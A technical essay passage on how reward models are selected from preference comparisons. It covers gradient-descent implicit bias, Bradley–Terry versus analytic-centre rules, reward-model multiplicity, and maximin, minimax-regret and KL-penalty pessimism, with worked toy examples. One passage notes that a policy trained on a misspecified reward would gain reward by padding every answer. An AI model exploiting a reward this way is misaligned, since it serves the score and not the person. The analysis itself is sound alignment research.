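Bogumił Kamiński of the Warsaw School of Economics examined the thesis, which includes both comparison studies. In his report, *Recenzja rozprawy doktorskiej Michała Wójcika* (2025), he approves of how the experiments were carried out but objects that the thesis states its conclusions too strongly, since they are not theorems and hold only under the experiments' assumptions, such as the distribution of the parameters. The five-segment results support his objection, because the centroid would have looked much better if the hidden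 functions had been typical members of the compatible set. The near-linear rule might also have done better if the simulated people's preferences had been nearly linear.

*On the choice of loss function in preference disaggregation* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, November 2026) relaxes some of these conditions. It compares UTADIS, which adds up the amounts by which the examples miss their classes, including a safety margin, with a version that adds up the squares of those amounts. The comparison uses the QS university rankings, four other published examples and several sets of simulated data.

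Squaring the shortfalls improved accuracy on the QS rankings by an average of 2.4 percentage points with 20 universities as examples. The largest-ball centre did about as well on the QS rankings and on additive simulated data, where the true rule belongs to the model family. But when 10% of the examples were wrong by two or more classes, squaring was up to 9.2 points less accurate than UTADIS, because it gives large errors much more influence. A compromise that squares only small shortfalls stayed within 1 point of full squaring when the examples were correct, and within 0.4 points of UTADIS in the main simulation with errors.

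Zhou, Piao and colleagues also fitted a likelihood model for ordered classes, which uses a logistic curve much as the Bradley–Terry model does. After tuning, it was significantly more accurate than squaring in 31 of 41 cases and less accurate in one. This supports treating answers as noisy from the start, at least when there is enough information to tune the model.

None of these simulations tests what happens when someone searches for the options that score highest under the chosen model, as training a policy does. The sorting study draws its test options at random and gives a rule as much credit for placing a mediocre option correctly as for placing the best one.

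## What ordinary reward-model training selects

Developers usually train a reward model by minimising a loss, without specifying a rule for choosing among the many models that fit the preference data. Training still selects one of these models, and for simple models we can work out which one.

### Two sums over the same slacks

Let dᵢ be the slack of comparison i, which is the preferred option's score minus the rejected option's score. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss maximises Σᵢ log σ(dᵢ), where σ is the logistic function, while the analytic centre maximises Σᵢ log dᵢ.

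Bradley–Terry: log σ(d₁) + log σ(d₂) + … + log σ(dₖ)
Analytic centre: log d₁ + log d₂ + … + log dₖ

Here σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) is the logistic function. The table shows how much each sum increases when the slack on one comparison increases slightly.

| Slack d | log σ(d) | Gain per unit of extra slack | log d | Gain per unit of extra slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.31 | 0.73 | undefined | – |
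| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −∞ | – |
| 0.1 | −0.64 | 0.48 | −2.30 | 10 |
| 1 | −0.31 | 0.27 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 10 | −0.00005 | 0.00005 | 2.30 | 0.10 |

Both sums increase with slack, with diminishing returns, and both count a comparison twice if it appears twice. They differ most at zero slack. The analytic centre can never violate a comparison, but Bradley–Terry training can, with a penalty that grows roughly in proportion to the violation. If the person in the triangle example also prefers brevity to accuracy, the answers conflict and there is no analytic centre, but the Bradley–Terry loss still has a minimum, at equal weights.

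The two sums also treat scale differently. The analytic centre needs a fixed budget, such as weights that add up to 1, because log d has no upper limit. On the same budget, the Bradley–Terry choice depends on the sharpness factor that multiplies the score gaps. For the two original comparisons, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, it gives:

| Sharpness | Weights on accuracy, clarity and brevity |
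|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 5 | (0.72, 0.28, 0) |
| Very large | (0.67, 0.33, 0) |

At low sharpness, log σ is nearly linear, so the loss depends on the total slack, and accuracy adds the most slack per unit of the budget. At very high sharpness, the smallest slack dominates the loss, and training produces UTAMP1's solution, which maximizes the smallest gap. Brevity gets none of the budget in any row because the loss has no term for the monotonicity constraint.

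### When a model can fit every comparison

Reward-model training normally doesn't limit the size of the weights. If some linear model gives every comparison a positive slack, doubling its weights doubles every slack and lowers the loss. No finite weights therefore minimize the loss, and the weights grow for as long as training continues. Their direction converges, and it determines how the model ranks options.

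Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out that direction for gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step down the slope of the loss. If aᵢ is the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected options, each step adds to the weights a multiple of

(1 − σ(d₁)) a₁ + (1 − σ(d₂)) a₂ + …

For large slacks, 1 − σ(d) is close to e⁻ᵈ. A comparison with a slack of 10 therefore pulls about seven times as hard as one with a slack of 12. As all the slacks grow, only the comparisons with the smallest slack still matter, and the weights turn towards the solution of

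minimise w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …
subject to w · aᵢ ≥ 1 for every comparison i

This is the maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest slack as large as possible for weights of a given length. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to this direction from any starting point if the steps are small enough. The result depends on the loss flattening out exponentially, as the logistic loss does. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed that it fails for losses that flatten out much more slowly.

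In the triangle example, the two comparisons require w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 and w₂ − w₃ ≥ 1. The shortest weight vector that satisfies both is (1, 0, −1). This model gives clarity zero weight and penalises brevity as heavily as it rewards accuracy. It scores P at 1 and Q at 0, and a policy trained on it would gain reward by padding every answer.

The person never expressed a dislike of short answers. The comparisons give no information about the total of the weights, because adding the same amount to all three leaves both score gaps unchanged. UTAMP1's (2/3, 1/3, 0) is the trained model's (1, 0, −1) divided by three, with one-third added to every weight. UTAMP1 and gradient descent both maximise the smallest gap, but UTAMP1 requires non-negative weights that add up to 1, whereas gradient descent favours a weight vector with a small norm, which brings the total to zero. A decision analyst who required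 that more brevity never hurts would have ruled out the trained model, because it gives brevity a negative weight.

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives a good argument for large margins: standard statistical bounds guarantee lower error on new data for classifiers with larger margins. For a reward model, "new data" means new comparisons drawn in the same way as the training set. If none of these comparisons are between a padded answer and a concise one of equal accuracy and clarity, the bounds give little assurance about a policy that pads its answers.

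### Early stopping, weight decay and starting points

Developers stop training long before the weights become infinite, so the starting point still matters. Suppose gradient descent starts from equal weights, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The two comparisons affect the weights equally strongly, and each step adds a multiple of (1, 0, −1). The table shows the weights over training time, measured as the number of steps multiplied by a small learning rate.

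| Training time | Slack on each comparison | Weights | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | Q |
| 0.35 | 0.17 | (0.50, 0.33, 0.17) | Q |
| 0.73 | 0.33 | (0.67, 0.33, 0) | P |
| 2.7 | 1 | (1.33, 0.33, −0.67) | P |
| 22,000 | 10 | (10.33, 0.33, −9.67) | P |

The first three rows lie on the line of models that UTAMP2 left tied. The second row is the model with the same margin on all three edges of the triangle, and the third is UTAMP1's solution. The stopping time determines the point on that line, and therefore the choice between P and Q. If training starts from zero instead, the model penalises brevity from the first step.

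As the last row suggests, training can take a very long time to approach the final direction. Soudry and colleagues proved that the distance from it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. They also trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because growing weights increased the loss on the examples it still misclassified. A developer who stops training when validation loss starts to rise therefore gets a different model from one who uses accuracy to decide when to stop.

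Stopping early also preserves the influence of repeated comparisons. If the second comparison appears five times, the theory of Soudry and colleagues implies that its slack eventually exceeds the first one's by about 1.6 (log 5). Both slacks keep growing, so this gap becomes negligible relative to them and the direction still tends to (1, 0, −1). By contrast, entering that comparison five times switched the analytic centre's choice from P to Q.

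Weight decay adds a penalty on the size of the weights, such as (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²), which gives the loss a minimum at finite weights. With λ = 0.1 and the second comparison entered five times, the best weights are about (1.94, 0.51, −2.45). Their direction approaches (1, 0, −1) as λ shrinks towards zero, but Soudry and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty generally doesn't give a maximum-margin solution. The penalty also pulls the total of the weights to zero, wherever training started. Without the penalty, the total in the table above stays at 1 because neither comparison affects it.

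The choice of optimiser also matters. Most developers use Adam, which rescales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradient. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024), Adam maximises the smallest slack relative to the largest single weight, instead of the overall length of the weights. The two criteria agree on (1, 0, −1), but they differ if the second comparison is half as large, with (0.5, 0.75, 0.25) preferred to (0.5, 0.25, 0.75). Gradient descent then tends towards (4, 1, −5) and Adam towards (3, 1, −3). Adam's limit therefore scores an accurate, unclear and short answer rated (1, 0, 0.9) above an answer rated zero on everything, while gradient descent's limit scores it below.

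This result about Adam assumes that each step uses the whole dataset, and it leaves out the small constant that software adds to prevent division by zero. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, proved that with one example per step, Adam can converge to gradient descent's solution on some datasets and to a different one on others. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, kept the constant and found that Adam first approaches its own kind of maximum-margin solution and turns towards gradient descent's much later. If the learning rate at step t is proportional to 1/t, the time this takes grows exponentially as the constant shrinks.

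### From linear models to neural networks

These theorems are about linear models, so they apply to a reward model if training adjusts only its final layer and some setting of that layer fits every comparison. Nacson and colleagues also cover networks of any depth whose layers are all linear. *Position* (2026) cites an extension by Lyu and Li to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Lyu and Li also saw margins keep growing in small image classifiers.

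A maximum margin is much less informative for a network's parameters than for three named weights. Soudry and colleagues note that a nonlinear network can have many equivalent maximum-margin solutions, so the one that training reaches must depend on other biases of the procedure. Reward models are also far from meeting the theorems' conditions, because developers often train them for only an epoch or two, on answers that contradict each other. For a large reward model, maximum margin describes one tendency of training and does not predict the result.

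Pretraining probably matters more. A reward model usually starts as a language model, whose features and parameters already reflect a huge amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama on the same comparisons, with the same loss and settings. They scored every word in the models' vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. The original language models differed in the same way before any preference training.

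With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. Training on about 100,000 comparisons or more mostly removed the difference between Gemma and Llama on this one dimension. In an exploratory test, models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Such differences can persist because gradient descent never changes what the comparisons leave untouched, such as the total weight in the triangle example.

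### Equally accurate, but different

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, but this accuracy cannot distinguish models that differ mainly on other responses. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task. For the largest model size, accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on assistant replies, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

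Eisenstein and colleagues then had each reward model choose the best of 16 responses. Two models from different pretraining seeds chose different responses more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Models from other pretraining seeds also scored a model's top-rated responses much lower than that model did. When they trained a policy against one of the summarisation reward models, the reward models' rankings of its outputs grew less alike, because the policy was moving towards responses that the comparison data constrained less.

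Some of this disagreement can come from the random seed of the final layer alone. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* found that ten reward outputs on shared features differed by more than an additive constant, which comparisons do not determine.

Accuracy also depends on whose responses the test uses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, used a strong reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences and trained other reward models on its judgements. They varied the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own outputs, with the rest from a standard dataset, UltraFeedback. Three of the resulting models were almost equally accurate on UltraFeedback:

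| Share of pairs from the policy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Variance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.758 | 0.640 | 0.555 |
| 25% | 0.754 | 0.616 | 0.438 |
| 0% | 0.762 | 0.587 | 0.314 |

The most accurate model on UltraFeedback was the least accurate on the responses it would have to score during reinforcement learning. Its scores for those responses also differed least, as the last column shows. Razin and colleagues proved that a policy improves very slowly if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks them all correctly. They confirmed this by compressing the true reward's score gaps without changing its rankings. Policies improved more slowly when trained on this perfectly accurate model than on any of several inaccurate ones. The model would still be ideal for picking the best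 of several responses, because only the ranking matters there.

More recent experiments with off-the-shelf reward models gave similar results. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models against each of 13 reward models, again using another reward model as the ground truth. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's true improvement was below 0.4, and in some settings negative. They improved the accuracy measure by ignoring errors on responses that score below the policy's average, since training rarely moves a policy towards those responses, but the correlation still stayed below 0.4.

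*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a widely used accuracy benchmark, reports that reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on it produced similarly good policies. Sharing a starting model with the policy mattered more than the score. High-scoring reward models often failed to improve a policy that started from a different model than they did.

### Earlier explicit rules

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour instead of comparisons, met the selection problem early and at first answered it openly. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so it always fits. To choose something more useful, they proposed a linear program:

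maximise: the sum over states of (value of the expert's action − value of the best other action) − λ × (sum of the absolute rewards)
subject to: the expert's action is optimal in every state, and no reward exceeds a fixed size

The first term favours rewards under which departing from the expert's behaviour would lose a lot of reward. The second favours simple rewards, with zeros in most states. The rule adds up the gaps, whereas a maximum-margin rule uses only the smallest.

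The same recipe works on the triangle's comparisons if every weight must lie between −1 and 1. The two gaps add up to w₁ − w₃, so the first term is largest when accuracy has weight 1 and brevity has weight −1, whatever the weight on clarity. The simplicity penalty then sets clarity's weight to zero, which gives (1, 0, −1) again for any λ between 0 and 1. With λ above 1, the program sets every weight to zero. If the weights must instead be non-negative and add up to 1, the program puts all the weight on accuracy.

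Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, applies its rule to behaviour. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the expert's average feature totals, it picks the most random one. In the simplest case, where actions have predictable results, a trajectory's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its return:

P(τ) ∝ exp(w · Φ(τ))

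With only two possible trajectories, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The same problem arises when the expert always follows one trajectory and some weights give it a strictly higher reward than any other. Scaling up those weights always improves the fit, so there is no finite solution.

Maximum entropy determines which behaviour to predict, but more than one reward can explain that behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli define the compatible set for a maximum-entropy expert as every reward for which the expert's policy maximises return plus a bonus for randomness. Potential shaping changes the reward without changing that policy, so the set contains many rewards.

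### How arbitrary is the choice?

Some reward-learning methods select a reward by a definite rule. On data that a linear model can fit, gradient descent tends toward a specific solution, and Ng and Russell stated their selection criterion in full. Taken literally, then, Lazzati and Metelli's claim is too strong when they write that most methods, including the best-known ones for demonstrations and comparisons, take an "arbitrary" reward from the compatible set and then act as if it were the true one.

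Training a neural network is closer to sampling a reward model at random. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) describes training as defining a probability distribution over models of similar quality, from which the final model is usually a single sample. The 25 reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues were such samples. Christian and colleagues found that the choice of base model shifts the distribution in a consistent direction, so it is far from uniform. Optimizing the average reward gives the best expected return if the probabilities are right, but optimizing a single sample has no such guarantee.

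Lazzati and Metelli mainly object that these methods give no reason to expect the chosen reward to work well in its intended use, and no estimate of the loss if it is wrong. This objection applies equally to random choices and to rules with an exact definition. The weights (1, 0, −1), for example, follow from a theorem but still penalise brevity, even though the person gave no reason to do so.

Some researchers make part of the choice explicit. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which fixes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, kept a probability distribution over the reward's weights while asking questions, rather than committing to one reward. They chose questions to settle only the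 differences that affect a stated goal, such as how the reward ranks trajectories. In their experiments, which included a simulated assistive robot, the resulting rewards transferred better to new settings than rewards learned from questions chosen to determine every weight.

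## Pessimistic and regret-based choices

Any rule that selects one model exposes the policy to that model's errors, such as the penalty on short answers that gradient descent produced from two comparisons. An analyst can instead find the worst result each available decision could have under any model in the compatible set, and choose the decision whose worst result is least bad.

The choice then depends on what counts as bad. The maximin rule looks at a decision's value under the worst compatible model. The minimax regret rule looks at how far the decision could fall short of the best one available:

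maximin: choose a to maximise [min over w of V(a, w)]
minimax regret: choose a to minimise [max over w and b of (V(b, w) − V(a, w))]

Here V(a, w) is the value of decision a if w is the true model, and b runs over all the available decisions.

### Worst value and greatest regret

In the triangle of weights, the accurate but unreadable answer P is worth w₁, which ranges from 1/3 to 1. The middling answer Q is worth 0.55 throughout. Maximin picks Q because 0.55 is higher than P's lowest value of 1/3.

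Minimax regret picks P because its largest regret is smaller than Q's. The regret from giving P is largest at equal weights, where Q would have been worth 0.217 more. The regret from giving Q is largest when accuracy has all the weight, where P would have been worth 0.45 more.

The assistant can lower its greatest regret further by choosing at random. If it gives P with probability p, its expected regret is 0.217p at equal weights and 0.45(1 − p) when only accuracy counts. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 0.675.

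| Decision | Worst value | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.333 | 0.217 |
| Q | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| P with probability 0.675, otherwise Q | 0.404 | 0.146 |

Randomising between these two answers doesn't help maximin, because any chance of giving P brings the worst value below 0.55.

Neither rule is hard to compute for a short list of options. An option's greatest regret is the largest lead any rival can have over it, and the linear programs that test for possible preference already compute those leads.

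### A third answer

Regret depends on what else the assistant could have done. Suppose it can also give S = (0.4, 1, 1), which is clear and short but mostly inaccurate. S is worth 1 − 0.6w₁.

| Answer | Value at equal weights | Value if only accuracy counts | Worst value | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.467 |
| Q | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| S | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.600 |

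Minimax regret now picks Q instead of P because adding S increases P's regret at equal weights. P and Q themselves haven't changed, and the rule doesn't pick S. With a language model, the alternatives include every response it could write, so a regret calculation can depend on a response that nobody has looked at. Maximin doesn't have this problem, because an option's worst value doesn't depend on the alternatives.

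### A single worst-case reward

Maximin judges P at equal weights and S with all the weight on accuracy, so it compares decisions without selecting a model. Under some conditions, though, there is one reward model for which the maximin policy is also an ordinary optimal policy. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees this if the compatible set is convex, closed and bounded, value is linear in the weights, and the agent can randomise among finitely many options:

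max over π of [min over w of w · Φ(π)] = min over w of [max over π of w · Φ(π)]

The policy that solves the left side and the model that solves the right side form a saddle point. No other policy has a higher value under that model, and no other model gives that policy a lower value.

With P, Q and S available, the maximin policy gives P with probability 0.375 and S otherwise. Its expected rating is 0.625 on every feature, so it earns 0.625 whatever the weights are, more than Q's 0.55. The matching worst-case reward puts 0.625 of the weight on accuracy, for example (0.625, 0.25, 0.125), and no policy can earn more than 0.625 under it.

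Training on the worst-case reward in the usual way can produce a policy with a low worst-case value. P and S both score exactly 0.625 under this reward, so an optimiser could equally return a policy that always gives P, which is worth only 0.333 in the worst case, or one that always gives S, which is worth 0.4. Both policies have a lower worst-case value than Q, even though this reward rates Q below P and S.

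The lowest-total-score rule from decision analysis sounds pessimistic but offers even less protection. It chooses the compatible model that gives a set of options the lowest total score, and Wójcik and colleagues included it in their simulations. For P, Q and S the total is 1.55 + 0.4w₁, so the rule selects equal weights. S then has the highest score, 0.8, although it could be worth as little as 0.4. The rule minimizes the total and does not account for how low the winning option's score could be under a different model.

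### Two kinds of pessimism

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed dataset, have used both sides of the minimax equation to define pessimism. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) distinguishes the two definitions. Policy-centric pessimism chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. Value-centric pessimism finds the model under which the best achievable value is lowest, then follows that model's optimal policy.

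Their example has two actions, x and y, and two candidate models, here called A and B:

| Action | Value if A is true | Value if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.49 |
| y | 0 | 0.51 |

Policy-centric pessimism picks x, whose worst value is 0.49. Value-centric pessimism selects model B, because its best action is worth only 0.51, and therefore picks y. Choosing y loses 1 if A is true, whereas choosing x loses only 0.02 if B is true. The minimax theorem doesn't justify the value-centric choice, because a set of two separate models is not convex.

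Maximin has a weakness in the same example if the agent can randomise. Taking x half the time raises the guaranteed minimum from 0.49 to 0.50, so a strict maximin agent would randomise this way, giving up 0.5 if A is true to gain 0.01 if B is true. Minimax regret takes x about 98% of the time.

Liu and colleagues base their own method on regret. It chooses a randomised policy that minimises the greatest shortfall, after reducing the shortfall under each model by some amount. The reduction is larger if the other candidates disagree with that model about the situations its best policy would reach, so models whose best policies have little support in the data count for less.

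In another of their examples, action x is worth 1 under one candidate and 0 under the other, y is the reverse, and a third action z is worth at least 0.99 under both. Their method picks z. An agent that follows the optimal policy for either candidate never picks z, because z is not the best action under either.

### Scores without a fixed zero

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt leave an additive constant undetermined in every reward model. Regret is the difference between two scores from the same model, so the constant cancels. Maximin compares scores across models, so the constants can affect which answer it chooses.

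Suppose the set contains only two models from the triangle, one with equal weights and one with all the weight on accuracy. Subtracting 1 from every score under the accuracy-only model doesn't change the choices it predicts. But P's worst value is now 0 and Q's is −0.45, so maximin switches from Q to P. In an ensemble of networks, one member with a low additive constant can supply the minimum for every response, so that the other members have no influence.

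The usual remedy is to score each policy by its gain over a baseline. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, subtract the average reward of a calibration policy, which cancels any term that depends only on the prompt. However, the choice of baseline can change which policy maximin picks. With Q as the baseline, P's worst gain is −0.217 and Q's is 0, so maximin picks Q. With P as the baseline, Q's worst gain is −0.45 and P's is 0, so it picks P. Whenever the comparisons leave the order of two policies undecided, maximin picks whichever one is the baseline. When choosing among single answers, it replaces the baseline only with an answer that every compatible model scores higher, which is a strict form of necessary preference.

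A baseline doesn't fix the scale of the scores either. If the analyst sets the weight on accuracy to 1, instead of making the weights add up to 1, P is always worth 1 and Q is worth between 0.55 and 1.65. Maximin without a baseline then picks P instead of Q. The greatest regret is 0.65 for P and 0.45 for Q, so minimax regret picks Q instead of P. The worst-case rules avoid the centroid's assumption that all models are equally likely, but they still depend on how the analyst normalises the scores.

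### Penalising what the comparisons barely cover

When the answers are noisy, the natural set for a worst-case calculation is a confidence region around the fitted model. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that the calculation reduces to a simple penalty when the reward is linear.

They first fit weights θ̂ with the Bradley–Terry model. If zᵢ is the difference between the features of the two options in comparison i, the matrix

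Σ = average of zᵢzᵢᵀ over the comparisons

records how much the comparisons varied in each direction. The confidence region contains the weights θ that satisfy

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ f²

This region is narrow in directions in which the comparisons varied a lot and wide in the others. Its size f shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

Now let x be a policy's expected features minus those of a fixed reference. Any θ in the region equals θ̂ plus some error u, so the policy's value is θ̂ · x + u · x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, u · x can be no lower than −f√(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), and some error in the region reaches that bound. The worst-case value is therefore

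pessimistic value = θ̂ · x − f√(xᵀΣ⁻¹x)

The method picks the policy for which this is highest.

Suppose 90 of 100 comparisons varied only accuracy and the other 10 varied only brevity, each by one unit. Then Σ has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let the fitted weights be 0.8 for accuracy and 1.0 for brevity, and let f = 0.2.

| Improvement over the reference | Fitted value | Penalty | Pessimistic value |
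|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of accuracy | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| One unit of brevity | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The plain fit scores the improvement in brevity higher than the improvement in accuracy, but the pessimistic estimate reverses that order. The penalty for brevity is three times as large as the penalty for accuracy because there were a ninth as many comparisons for brevity.

Without a reference, the penalty can become meaningless. Zhu and colleagues show this with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The actions differ only in the second feature, so comparisons between them give no information about the weight on the first. If the penalty is computed from the raw features, it therefore has no upper limit. Subtracting the features of one action, used as the reference, removes the shared feature and makes the penalty moderate. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the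 most common feature list in the data as the reference.

### Which policies need coverage

Write V(π) for a policy's true value relative to the reference and L(π) for its pessimistic value. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one the method picks. If the true weights lie in the confidence region, then L(π) ≤ V(π) for every policy. Since π̂ has the highest pessimistic value,

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − L(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − L(π*) ≤ 2 × (penalty of π*)

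The loss is small if the comparisons cover the features of the best policy well, relative to the reference. They don't have to cover bad policies, because a poorly covered policy gets a large penalty and is chosen only if its estimated reward is high enough to outweigh it. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this condition single-policy coverage, as opposed to all-policy coverage.

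The argument also works with any other policy in place of π*. If the best policy is poorly covered, the method still does nearly as well as any well-covered policy, but it may never try the best one.

A plain fit has no such guarantee, because it can pick an option that looks good only because few comparisons involved it. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four actions in which the plain fit's expected loss is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n, while the pessimistic method's loss falls in proportion to 1/√n. This example doesn't show how often the plain fit fails in practice.

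When decisions have several steps, data that cover the best policy may not be enough. Liu and colleagues build problems with only four candidate value functions and data that cover the best policy well. Two opening actions differ in value by a small amount Δ. The inferior one is nearly as good only if the agent follows it with a particular action that never occurs in the data, and a similar-looking action at that step does serious harm. An agent that avoids the untested actions and guesses between the openings loses about half a unit on average, however small Δ is. If there are enough states, an agent needs on the order of 1/Δ² observations to do better than guessing.

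### When a penalty for moving is enough

Zhu and colleagues warn that their method may not be directly usable with a neural reward model, whose features change during training. They point out that the usual RLHF penalty is a rough substitute, because it keeps the policy close to its starting point and therefore to the responses that the data cover.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, make this more precise. They study the standard penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy π₀. Under that objective the best policy for any reward r is

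π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an optimal policy can raise or lower a response's probability under the reference policy by at most a factor of exp(1/β). Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover every policy that could be optimal, so the learner can use the fitted reward model without subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. This approach is called "greedy sampling".

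The number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the best achievable objective provably grows in proportion to 1/ε. This matches the rate for pessimistic methods under the Bradley–Terry model. For more general preference models, the best earlier bound was proportional to 1/ε².

This is consistent with the four-action example. The agent there faces no penalty and always takes the action with the highest fitted score, so it can put all its probability on an action that the data barely cover. Wu and colleagues also measure success by reward minus the penalty, so a policy can be nearly optimal by that measure and still miss a much better response far from the reference.

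How much protection the penalty gives depends on β. Suppose the reference policy gives P and Q equally often:

| β | P's probability at equal weights | P's probability if only accuracy counts | Largest possible change in a response's likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 61% | 2.7 times |
| 0.1 | 10% | 99% | 22,000 times |

The choice of model from the triangle has little effect on what the assistant does when β = 1, but almost entirely determines it when β = 0.1. Wu and colleagues' bound for learning from new comparisons as they arrive contains the factor exp(1/β), so it too is informative only when β is not small.

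The KL penalty also fixes value-centric pessimism, because each reward now has exactly one optimal policy. An optimiser that trains on the worst-case reward of a convex set can therefore no longer return the wrong one of several tied policies. Liu and colleagues find that with such a penalty, policy-centric and value-centric pessimism both have well-behaved guarantees. The offline method that Chen and colleagues describe is value-centric in form. It adds a multiple of the largest improvement over the calibration policy that any policy can achieve under the reward model, net of the KL penalty, to the Bradley–Terry loss. Among reward models that fit about equally well, it therefore selects the one for which this improvement is smallest.

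Keeping the best of several responses involves no KL penalty, so any pessimism must be built into the scores. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, compute a confidence interval for each response's reward and keep the response with the highest lower limit. Their model allows some annotators to be less reliable than others. They prove that the expected loss falls in proportion to 1/√n.

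### Predicting a difference instead of choosing

Sometimes the task is to estimate how much a person prefers one policy to another, for which a number is more useful than a decision. Lazzati and Metelli treat both tasks with one formula. Let loss(r, x) be the cost of output x if r is the true reward. Their robust rule is

choose x to minimise [max over compatible r of loss(r, x)]

If x is a policy and the loss is its shortfall from the best policy, this is minimax regret. If x is a number and the loss is its distance from the true difference in return, the solution is very simple. The possible differences form an interval from m to M, because the compatible set is convex. The point farthest from any guess is one of the two ends, so the best guess is the midpoint, and its error is at most half the width:

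x = (M + m)/2, greatest error = (M − m)/2

The Rob-ReL algorithm finds m and M by two searches over rewards. Each search alternates between adjusting the reward to lower or raise the difference and increasing the penalty on any constraint the reward violates. The constraints can come from comparisons of trajectories, comparisons of whole policies and demonstrations by someone who acts nearly optimally. Rob-ReL estimates the policies and the environment's behaviour from samples, and the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

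In a demonstration of Rob-ReL, a simulated person called Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. An agent drives along a three-lane road for five steps and collects value from the items it passes. Rob-ReL estimates how much Alice prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. Six pieces of feedback narrow this difference to between −0.62 and 1.02, so Rob-ReL outputs the midpoint, 0.2, with an error bound of 0.82. The true difference is 0.39, so the actual error is 0.19. A method that used an arbitrary reward compatible with the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

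The range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't determine which policy Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli treat the error bound as a measure of how uninformative the feedback is for the task. If the bound is too large, someone has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. This measure refines Skalse and colleagues' test, which establishes only whether the ambiguity could matter.

In the triangle, P's lead over Q ranges from −0.217 to 0.45. Estimating the lead by the midpoint, 0.117, gives an error of at most 0.333. The midpoint is positive exactly when P has the smaller maximum regret, so with two options, choosing P when the midpoint is positive and Q when it is negative is the same as applying minimax regret.

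When the output is a reward function, the robust choice is the centre of the smallest ball that encloses the compatible set, with distance measured by the loss. Lazzati and Metelli stress that this reward need not belong to the set, although most reward-learning research tries to recover a member of it. If the set is convex and distance is measured in a straight line, the centre lies inside. It can fall outside if the set is in separate pieces, as it was when one of three contradictory answers could be wrong. In that example, the centre is at equal weights. That reward minimises the largest distance to any candidate, which limits error, but it describes the person poorly.

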